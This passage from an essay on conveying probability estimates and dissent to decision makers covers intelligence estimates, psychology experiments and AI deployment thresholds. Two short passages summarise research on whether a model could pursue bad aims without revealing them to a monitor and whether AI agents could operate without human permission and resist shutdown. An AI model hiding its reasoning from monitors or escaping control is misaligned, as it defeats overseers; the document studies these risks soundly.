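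By this reasoning, "50% to 70%" and "20% to 100%" both mean 60% to a decision maker who knows nothing more. An analyst who gives a range therefore implies a point estimate without stating it, and leaves the reader to decide how much weight each judgment deserves. The reader is usually less able to do this than the analyst. For example, a president may barely know the people in the room, while those people's colleagues know who tends to exaggerate.

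Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given Obama one probability and one statement of responsiveness. They sketch three versions, all starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound:

| Outlook | What analysts might believe in a month |
|---|---|
| Little left to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Small shifts | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 0% (a 5% chance) |
| A decisive answer is possible | 100% (a 35% chance), 0% (a 15% chance) or still 70% (a 50% chance) |

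The possible future estimates in each row average 70%, as they must. Waiting is most useful when a decisive answer is possible and least useful when there is little left to learn, so a president could reasonably wait in the first case and act at once in the second.

To produce these figures, analysts would share all the evidence and make individual estimates. They would then combine the estimates, weighting each by its credibility, perhaps with the help of a "synthesizer" who judges the analysts' reasoning but makes no estimate. Analysts who know their estimates will be combined might exaggerate to pull the result their way. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that colleagues can give less weight to anyone they catch exaggerating, and that analysts face the same temptation when they argue in front of a president.

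The argument is correct once the weights are settled, but people often disagree about them. If the report gives only the five AI evaluators' mean of 5.3%, a board member who thinks E misread the question can't exclude E's estimate, and one who thinks only E understood the safeguards can't give it more weight.

The argument also gives poor guidance when probabilities are small. The midpoint of "0.1% to 20%" is about 10%, five times the decision threshold and higher than four of the five estimates. The geometric mean is 1.4%, which is below the threshold. So a reader can't tell which point the range implies. Friedman and Zeckhauser notice a version of this problem themselves. If "remote" covers zero to 10%, it implies 5%, which they say may grossly exaggerate what analysts mean when they apply the word to a North Korean nuclear attack.

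Sometimes the best estimate is outside the range of individual estimates, as with the two evaluators who found separate safeguard flaws and each said 25%, when the answer was 50%. This is why Friedman and Zeckhauser insist that analysts share their evidence first, though outside evaluators of AI models often can't share theirs.

Friedman himself was less strict when NPR asked how analysts should have briefed Obama. He would have told the president that the chance was 65%, that personal estimates ranged from 40% to 95%, and that after nine months of watching the compound this was probably the best the analysts could do. The interviewer said a president would immediately ask who had given the low figure. Friedman agreed and said a good briefing should prompt such questions.

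That version is better than the one in the paper, and the case for it is stronger in AI than in intelligence analysis. A CIA synthesizer has no product to launch, but at an AI company, the person who decides how much weight to give E's estimate may work for the people who want to release the model. The board therefore needs to see the individual estimates as well as the combined figure. If it receives only the individual estimates, it may do what Obama did and settle on a number that none of its advisers would defend.

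### How intelligence agencies record dissent

The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section requires National Intelligence Estimates, the joint reports of American intelligence agencies, to include alternative views held by individual agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a looser wording, under which the council included such views whenever it considered this appropriate. Alternative views can appear in the main text or in what officials call "footnotes", while the estimate's conclusions remain the official position.

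ODNI's Directive 203 extends the principle to other reports. Analysts must tell their customers about significant disagreements between agencies. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when an improbable event could have severe effects, and identify signs that would make each alternative more or less likely. Analysts who think a report is biased can complain in confidence to an ombuds, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. But the directive doesn't prescribe a format for dissent, so an agency can comply without giving a probability and can put the dissent on the last page.

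The October 2002 estimate on Iraq would have passed most of these tests. The first paragraph of its *Key Judgments* (2002) stated that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". A parenthesis right after this referred readers to the alternative view of INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to build nuclear weapons. Much of the argument that it did rested on aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. INR thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, and the Energy Department also rejected the centrifuge theory.

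The dissenters were right about the estimate's most alarming claim but not about everything, since even INR saw signs of at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear-weapons capabilities. In 2004 a Senate committee found that the estimate's main judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

What happened to the dissent depended on which version people read:

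- *The president's summary.* The National Journal (2006) reported that senior officials repeatedly cited the tubes without mentioning the split, and later said that President Bush had not known about it. But according to the National Journal, his one-page summary had stated that Energy and State disagreed. The White House refused to declassify the summary, so outsiders couldn't check the wording.
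- *The classified estimate.* The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. The pointer to INR's view was in the opening paragraph, so the rest could have known that a dissent existed, but most of them never read the detailed arguments.
- *The public version.* The government published a white paper before the war that left out the dissents of Energy, State and the Air Force, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found. It also cut the words that marked judgments as judgments. "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" lost its first two words and became a fact. (BW stands for biological weapons.) The Senate committee concluded that the public had received an inaccurate impression of what the agencies believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

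Another part of INR's dissent called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Fox News' *White House Releases Iraq WMD Report* recounts that President Bush nevertheless repeated the allegation in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and that his officials later disowned it. The dissent was well recorded, but it changed very little. The record was useful afterwards because it let investigators establish who had been right, but that did not help decision makers at the time.

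US intelligence agencies published their disagreement about the origin of COVID-19 as the main finding. In a declassified summary from August 2021, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection had most likely come from an infected animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory incident was most likely. Analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation. The summary gave each group's reasons and the points on which the agencies agreed, including that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

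Reporting the split between agencies is much more honest than forcing a consensus, but it encourages readers to count agencies like votes. None of the camps gave a probability, so an agency that leaned 55% towards an animal origin would count the same as one that leaned 90%. When the Energy Department moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence, the count changed by one each time, and readers could not tell whether either agency had moved by five percentage points or by fifty. The wording also put a confidence level and "most likely" in the same sentence, the kind of mixture that Directive 203 is meant to prevent.

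At least some readers responded by asking for the evidence. In March 2023 Congress unanimously passed a law ordering ODNI to declassify information about possible links between the virus and a laboratory in Wuhan. The resulting June report still described a split.

### Camps without numbers in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs on behalf of some 30 governments, also describes camps. The January 2025 edition states that expert opinion varied greatly on whether people could lose control of AI systems within the next several years. Some considered this implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe.

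A minister who reads this learns that the question is open and that worried experts are not all predicting disaster, but not how many experts hold each view, who they are, or whether "modest" means 1% or 20%. Vague wording is understandable in a document that about a hundred authors have to accept, but the Forecasting Research Institute put figures on a similar dispute. A survey of the report's authors, printed beside the paragraph on the three camps, would show how large each camp is without requiring anyone to agree.

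### METR's claim-by-claim reviews

METR has developed a more precise way to disagree with an AI developer. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators broke Anthropic's argument into separate claims and gave each one up to three ratings. One rating covers the reasoning, another covers whether Anthropic supplied enough information, and the last is whether METR believes the claim, on any evidence. METR used the same layout for the February 2026 Risk Report, where its ratings included these:

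| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from this source is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
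| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

The table shows that METR accepted the conclusion but doubted the step that was supposed to lead to it. A single verdict of "METR agrees" would have been true but misleading, because it would have left out that doubt. Knowing both, a board could release the model because the reviewers thought the risk was very low, and also order better evidence before the next release because the same argument might fail for a stronger model.

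The layout also makes partial disagreement visible. In the 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic on all nine routes by which a model might sabotage people's work, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind them. One of those two was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without stating them in reasoning a monitor could read. It considered this unlikely and still accepted the overall conclusion, though with slightly less confidence. In METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's March sabotage report for Opus 4.6, disagreements have their own heading in the opening summary, where a hurried reader will find them.

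But the ratings don't contain any probabilities. "Agree" means little when the claim is that a risk is "very low" and neither side has defined the phrase. METR's 2025 review has the same slip as Anthropic's June 2026 system card. In the opening summary, METR agrees that sabotage risk is "low", but later it agrees that the risk from internal use is "very low". Adding a column for METR's own probability for each claim would solve this. The layout also presents METR as a single reviewer, so it can't show differences among METR's staff unless they add a note.

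Reviewers and developers also settle some disagreements before anyone else reads about them. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, although some of these are new. Anthropic had fixed many of the dropped issues in its own report. The fixes improved the report, but readers can't see how much the first draft needed correcting. METR handled this better in 2026, when it published two reviews of the Risk Report, one of the report as received and one that allowed for expected corrections. It recommended the first to readers.

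Anthropic also commissions dissent from its own staff. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of the 2025 sabotage report, and METR received the unredacted draft. METR also received an internal review of the February 2026 report in a non-public document. Internal reviewers can see things that outsiders can't, but they work for the same company as the people they criticise, so it helps if an outsider reads their reviews. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. It also asked the company to confirm other key assumptions in a checklist, but could not publish the answers.

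Outside review still depends on someone asking for it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could request an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not done so.

### What reviewers leave out

METR is unusually open about the limits on what it publishes. When it reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic could request redactions or veto publication, but did neither. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

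It got better terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for permission. But METR disclosed other constraints:

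- Any company could leave the study without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
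- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. I am less worried about the silent exit at these four companies than about the possibility that others might copy it.

If the company with the worst results can withdraw unseen, the remaining results look better than they should. In the five-evaluator example, E's unannounced departure would take the mean below the threshold. A rule requiring the report to name everyone who started and record who left would prevent this without revealing any confidential findings.

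People also need to feel safe disagreeing. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety and feared that its messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job.

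A decision maker has to judge how strongly a lack of recorded dissent indicates agreement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone on a panel seriously disagrees with its conclusion. If that person would speak up nine times out of ten, a report without dissent lowers the chance of hidden disagreement to about 9%. If fear of the consequences means they would speak up only three times out of ten, it lowers the chance only to about 41%.

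## How decision makers respond to numbers, ranges and conflict

Many intelligence professionals fear that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq avoided percentages because they "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages. If they are right, a board that reads "1%" may release a model it would have held back after reading "unlikely", only because the number looks scientific.

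### Testing the illusion of rigor

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) derives testable predictions from the fear that numbers create an illusion of rigor. If they do, people who see numbers should be more willing to approve risky actions, or at least react more strongly to good and bad odds. They should also be less willing to wait for more information.

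The researchers recruited 208 officials at the National War College, 199 at Air University (another American military college) and 1,458 people online. The War College and online participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight an insurgency. Some saw each probability as one of seven verbal terms, and others saw it as a percentage. The probabilities also varied within each scenario. In the rescue, for example, the chance that the hostages were in the suspected compound was 50%, 65% or 80%. The Air University officials read only the 65% version of the rescue. Everyone rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

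| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| War College officials | Middle version of the rescue | −0.92 |
| Air University officials | Middle version of the rescue | −0.81 |
| Online participants | All | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make any of the groups more willing to act overall, or make promising plans more attractive. They did make people more willing to wait. Among the Air University officials, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

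This is good evidence against the original fear. It is weaker evidence that numbers make officials cautious, because almost all of their caution came from one version of one scenario. In that version, the numbers may have made officials more cautious simply because they implied a higher risk than the words did. Friedman and colleagues converted each term to a percentage near the middle of its official band, so "unlikely" became 35%, but they cite a review which found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Officials who saw numbers therefore read that the rescue had a 35% chance of hurting civilians, while officials who saw words probably imagined about half that.

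Percentages could have the opposite effect on an AI company's board. If board members take "unlikely" to mean 16% and then learn that the evaluators meant 1%, they will probably become more willing to release the model. That would be sensible if the 1% is well founded.

Both versions of the rescue scenario also included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore tested only numbers that came with a warning, and a "1%" without one might still look more scientific than it is. Evaluators can add the same warning in one sentence.

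### The cost to evaluators' accuracy

The people making the estimates had more trouble with numbers. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and another 1,561 people online 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. They answered either in percentages or with the seven terms. Before scoring the answers, the researchers converted both kinds to the same set of values so that the finer detail of percentages wouldn't affect the scores. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap was 11% for the online participants.

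Officials who used percentages gave more extreme answers than colleagues who used words. Their percentages were 26 points from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the words, and this difference accounted for the whole gap in accuracy. Someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, but on a verbal scale may choose "very likely", which can mean as little as 80% under Directive 203.

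The size of the gap depends partly on which probabilities the words are taken to mean. The officials' gap fell from 14% to 6% when the researchers scored the terms by their usual meanings instead of equal bands, and to 8% when they used the Directive 203 bands. The original gap also came mostly from the least accurate officials. It fell to 5% when the least accurate quarter were excluded, and there was no significant difference among the more accurate half.

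Frontier AI evaluators' estimates are often close to zero, so this bias is another reason to distrust a quick "0.1%" given without reasoning. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct the bias, though they did not test this in the study.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Evaluators who worry that a single number looks too exact can add a range or a verbal warning, but they may fear that either will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this on 1,122 people, who read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone given the unemployment text read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group read only that, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read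 that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal hedge | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), which is a large effect for one sentence. The range lowered it by only 0.17, which could be due to chance. The hedge also slightly reduced trust in the writers, but this effect did not appear in a second experiment.

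Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a case closer to risk assessment. Early in the pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% reduced trust in the number slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source. A hedge without numbers reduced trust in both. In a further study of 2,309 people in Britain, ranges around projected deaths also did little harm to trust. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic study in which a range of projected deaths lowered people's trust in scientists.

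A hedge that lowers readers' trust in an estimate may be appropriate, because a board should trust a poorly founded estimate less than a well-founded one. But "somewhat higher or lower" makes readers more doubtful and doesn't specify how far off the figure could be. Anthropic's February rating of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" has the same weakness.

A range may not inform readers much either if they can't tell whether it is wide. In their second experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the unemployment range without significantly changing how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suggest that readers lacked the context to judge the range's width. Few people know whether 70,000 either way is a lot for an unemployment figure. A board may have the same difficulty with "0.5% to 5%" unless evaluators explain that the range includes the 2% threshold and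 that its top is ten times its bottom.

### Experts who disagree

All these ranges came from a single source. A decision maker may react differently to a range that comes from disagreement among experts. Suppose two doctors each say that an operation has between a 25% and a 75% chance of success. Two other doctors disagree, one saying 25% and the other 75%. The patient is about equally uncertain in both cases, but people tend to prefer the doctors who agree.

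Three studies in Smithson's *Conflict Aversion* (1999) found evidence of conflict aversion, a preference for vague sources that agree over sources that conflict. People also thought the conflicting sources were less credible. But when the outcome was bad, they were almost evenly split between the two kinds of sources, which is an important exception for reports about catastrophes.

Smithson's later experiments show how strong the preference is. In *Conflict and Ambiguity* (Smithson, 2013), 395 adults compared pairs of forecasts. Sixty percent felt more uncertain when one expert predicted 2 degrees of global warming and another predicted 6 than when both predicted 2 to 6 degrees. Most participants also saw a conflict between two ranges that had the same midpoint but different widths. So if one evaluator says "4% to 6%" and another says "1% to 9%", a reader may think they disagree about the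 risk when they differ only in confidence.

Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 adults to choose between pairs of art experts who had examined 20 works for forgeries. In 82% of choices, participants preferred experts who agreed on an exact number of genuine works to experts who disagreed. They also preferred experts who gave the same range (for example, both saying that 8 to 12 works were genuine) to experts who gave conflicting numbers (one saying 8 and the other 12). They chose the pair who gave a range 65% of the time, but only 57% when they could see the experts' verdicts on each work. Readers may therefore mind disagreement less when they can see exactly which points are disputed, which is a point in favour of METR's claim-by-claim reviews.

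People may dislike conflict mainly when they can compare it with agreement. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025) found that when participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from a vague range or from conflicting sources. But when participants chose directly between a vague gamble and an otherwise identical conflicting one, they overwhelmingly chose the vague one. The first result is more relevant to a board, which normally receives one report about one model. The second is more relevant to a developer choosing among reviewers, who may prefer a panel that agrees to an equally well-informed panel that is divided.

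### Insurers with two estimates

The closest match to frontier AI comes from insurance, where professionals regularly make decisions about rare and costly events. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 80 people at American insurance companies, most of them actuaries. They were given two modelling firms' estimates of the yearly probability of severe damage to homes from fire, flood and hurricane, with $100,000 at stake for each home. They then named the lowest premium they would charge, excluding administrative costs.

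| The two firms' estimates | Geometric mean premium | Median premium |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 |

Insurers charged 25% more on average for the shared range, and 30% more for the conflict, than for an agreed 1%. Cabantous and colleagues attributed the increases to a dislike of uncertain probabilities, but some of the increase comes from averaging. The mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, which is 25% more.

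The researchers tried to allow for this, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin above the expected loss was about $630 when the firms agreed on 1%, $860 for the range and $820 for the conflict. The insurers still seem to have charged extra for uncertainty, but less than the paper reports.

The American insurers did not clearly charge more for conflict than for a range, since the difference in average premiums could be due to chance. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), an earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, did find higher premiums for conflict. The American medians point the same way, with a median premium for conflicting estimates of $1,925, close to the $2,000 implied by the more pessimistic firm's estimate. Because the median insurer added no margin when the firms agreed on 1%, this suggests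 that many insurers sided with the higher estimate instead of averaging the two.

Whether the insurers blamed the experts depended on the hazard. For house fires, all of them considered both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, the figures were 66% and 69%, so disagreement did not make the firms seem less competent. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers expect experts to agree about fires because there are plenty of data, while hurricane forecasts depend on the choice of climate model. This explanation is plausible, although each group had only 25 to 29 people. Judging the risk from a new AI model is much more like forecasting hurricanes than fires. Explaining this in a report before listing the estimates may stop a board from treating disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

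### How people combine advice

When people form their own probability from several advisers' forecasts, they mostly average them. *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions* (Budescu, Rantilla and colleagues, 2003) found in two experiments that people's final estimates resembled a weighted average, with more weight given to advisers who had more information or a better record. A board can weight evaluators this way only if the report includes what information each evaluator had and how accurate their past estimates were.

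People can give too much weight to agreement among advisers who rely on the same evidence. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) varied how much the advisers' evidence overlapped. More overlap should have made participants less confident, but it made no difference. Participants were more confident when the advisers agreed or said they were confident. So if five employees read the same test results and all say 1%, a board will probably feel surer than it should, and the report has to point out that their estimates are not independent.

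Advisers who sound certain also have too much influence. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) found that people combining two conflicting probabilities of a loss gave extra weight to an adviser who expressed certainty. The paper warns that advisers can exploit this by pretending to be sure. If one evaluator said a harm was impossible and another put it at 20%, a board that reacted this way would end up below the 10% average. This is another reason to forbid estimates of exactly 0%.

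### From experiments to boards and regulators

None of these experiments asked AI executives or regulators to judge estimates of AI risk. Most used members of the public, hypothetical choices and probabilities far above 1%. The difference in probability may matter a lot, because *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (2015) cites evidence that people dislike conflict most when probabilities are very low or very high. Conflicting estimates of a rare catastrophe could trouble a board more than the art and gambling experiments suggest.

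Incentives could change the results even more. An insurer that leans towards the higher of two estimates can protect itself by charging more. An AI company earns nothing from a model it holds back, so its board has a reason to lean towards the lower estimate. A regulator who expects blame for a disaster but little credit for a successful release has a reason to lean towards the higher one, as the insurer does. The same five estimates might lead a board to side with A and a regulator to side with E. A survey about hypothetical decisions cannot show how strong these pressures are.

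Board members can also question the evaluators, while participants in these experiments had to take the estimates as given. A director who learns that E's 20% comes from a specific flaw in the safeguards can ask for a test of that flaw, rather than having to average the estimates or pick a side. The experiments are a better guide to how people react to a summary they read alone and never discuss, which is how many executives will read a risk report.

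Developers and regulators could fill some of the gap by testing their own readers. They could take an old report, state its probabilities in words in one version and in numbers in another, and ask readers of each what they would decide. A single board is too small for this, because by the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect as large as the verbal hedge's effect on trust would take about 28 people per version, and detecting one as small as the range's effect would take about 540. A large regulator could run the smaller experiment with its own staff, and several developers could pool their executives.

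## From the report to the deployment decision

A decision maker who has read the five evaluators' estimates still has to decide whether to release the model. That decision also depends on how bad the harm would be and on the downsides of a delay, and evaluators usually have no special knowledge of either.

### Where the 2% threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model leads to the severe harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of delaying the release. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, and waiting costs *C*. Someone who wants the smallest expected loss should release the model only if

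*p* × *H* < *C*, or equivalently *p* < *C*/*H*.

Suppose a delay costs 1 unit, counting both lost revenue and customers who go without a useful product, and the harm would cost 50 units. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. The five estimates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%) lead to different decisions depending on how the evaluators summarise them:

| What the report gives | Expected loss from release | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
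|---|---|---|---|
| Median: 1% | 0.50 | 1 | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds: 1.44% | 0.72 | 1 | Release |
| Mean: 5.32% | 2.66 | 1 | Wait |
| "Very low", undefined | Unknown | 1 | Unknown |

Evaluators who choose a formula for combining probability judgments without telling the board have made the decision for it, even if they thought the choice was a technical detail. If they write "very low" instead of giving a number, the board has to guess one, and it will probably guess one that suits its plans.

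The choice of formula matters only if the harm would be between about 19 and 100 times as bad as the delay. Below that range, release is the better choice under all three numbers, and above it, waiting is. Evaluators can explain this in a sentence so that the board can work out whether it needs to think about averages at all.

A board that can't tell whether the mean or the median is right should lean towards waiting, because releasing the model by mistake loses more than waiting by mistake. Releasing loses 1.66 units more than waiting if the mean of 5.32% is correct, while waiting loses 0.5 units more than releasing if the median of 1% is correct. The board should therefore release the model only if it thinks the median is more than about three times as likely to be right as the mean.

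The formula assumes that waiting removes the risk. If a delay only gave the developer time to halve it, the loss from waiting would be 1 unit plus half the expected harm, and the threshold would double to 4%. The formula also assumes that the decision maker counts everyone's losses. If the company bore 10 of the 50 units and the victims bore the other 40, a board that cared only about the company would use a threshold of 10%. It would then release the model even if it used the mean.

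### The value of testing first

Sometimes the evaluators disagree about something a test could settle, and the board can do better by running the test than by releasing the model or waiting. Suppose they disagree mainly about whether a particular attack gets past the model's safeguards. They all accept that the probability of severe harm is 20% if the attack works and 0.5% if it doesn't, and the board puts the chance that it works at about 25%.

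1. Without a test, the overall probability of harm is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.5% = 5.375%. Releasing the model has an expected loss of 5.375% × 50, or about 2.69 units. Waiting costs 1 unit, so the board waits and loses 1.
2. If a test shows that the method works, releasing the model would have an expected loss of 20% × 50 = 10 units. The board waits and loses 1.
3. If the test shows that the method doesn't work, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.5% × 50 = 0.25 units. This is less than 1, so the board releases it.
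4. Before the result is known, the expected loss with a test is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375, or about 0.44 units.
5. The test reduces the expected loss from 1 to about 0.44, so it is worth paying up to about 0.56 units for it.

This calculation assumes that the test settles the question with certainty and without further delay. If testing delays the release, the loss from that delay must be subtracted from the 0.56 units. A test that gave the right answer only nine times out of ten, whether or not the method worked, would be worth 0.28 units. A test that was right eight times out of ten would be worth nothing, because even after a reassuring result the probability of harm would be 2% and the board would have no reason to release the model.

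Suppose another panel also averages 5.4%, but its members disagree about how many terrorist groups will try to misuse the model next year. No test can settle this disagreement before the launch, so the board's best option is to wait and lose 1 unit. The two cases would look identical in a report that gave the average but not its responsiveness to testing.

A test is also worthless if every result would lead to the same decision. If the probability of harm were 20% when the method worked and 3% when it didn't, the board should wait either way.

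### Other decision rules

Minimising expected loss requires a probability that the decision maker trusts. Someone who doesn't trust any of the averages can use a different rule, though these rules also disagree about the five evaluators:

| Rule | The five estimates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the worst credible estimate | E's 20% is above 2% | Wait |
| Use the median with a fourfold safety margin | 1% is above 0.5% | Wait |
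| Release if most evaluators are below the threshold | Three of five are | Release |
| Release only if all evaluators are below the threshold | D and E are not | Wait |

Acting on the worst credible estimate makes most sense when nobody could reverse the harm or compensate the victims. It also helps if one evaluator has found a flaw that the others missed. But the rule takes no account of how likely that evaluator is to be right, and it becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each evaluator independently had a 10% chance of giving an estimate above the threshold, a panel of five would block 41% of releases and a panel of 20 would block 88%. A developer could get more releases approved by consulting fewer people, or by deciding that E isn't "credible". Waiting has a worst case too, for instance if hospitals go without a model that would have found flaws in their software before criminals did.

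A safety margin is easier to apply consistently, because the decision maker can fix its size in advance. But it may count the same uncertainty twice, because a well-made estimate already allows for low confidence. A margin is justified when there is reason to expect estimates to err in one direction. If outside testers have usually got past a developer's safeguards three times as often as its own evaluators predicted, dividing the threshold by three corrects a known bias.

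Requiring unanimous agreement forces the majority to answer the dissenters' arguments, and a decision that everyone accepts is easier to defend. But the result depends on which option needs the agreement. The company would delay the model if all five evaluators had to agree to release it, but would release it if all five had to agree to delay it. Counting votes also treats D's 5% and E's 20% as the same vote, and a lone dissenter will come under pressure to give in.

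Expected loss is the best default rule, with a margin for any bias evident in the developer's record. The decision maker should choose the rule, and do so before seeing the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues explain that established risk management likewise sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. When most of the harm would fall on outsiders, a public authority should set at least the upper limit, since a company's own threshold will tend to be too high.

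### What European rules require

The most detailed requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. They can use words or numbers, and the code gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an acceptable format, although "unlikely" can't be compared with a 2% threshold.

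Signatories must also describe in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They normally use measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may add risk estimates. They must include a safety margin that allows for circumvented safeguards, the track record of similar assessments, and tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. Most of these are reasons to expect errors in one direction, so the margin need not count uncertainty twice. If a signatory does not find the risks acceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

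CSET, the Georgetown research centre, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but cannot freely adjust it just before a launch. The code weakens this restriction by letting signatories update their frameworks. They must record how and why they made each change and give the European AI Office the unredacted version within five business days, so a developer that raised its limit a month before a release would at least leave evidence.

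Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a report that justifies their decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must contain the risk estimates, along with uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. But the requirements for estimating and documenting risk don't call for each evaluator's estimate or the formula used to combine the estimates. A developer could submit the median of 1% without mentioning E. An outside evaluator's dissent has a better chance of reaching the AI Office, because signatories must include available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality.

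The AI Office needs people who can question these justifications. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### Company policies and the problem of rivals

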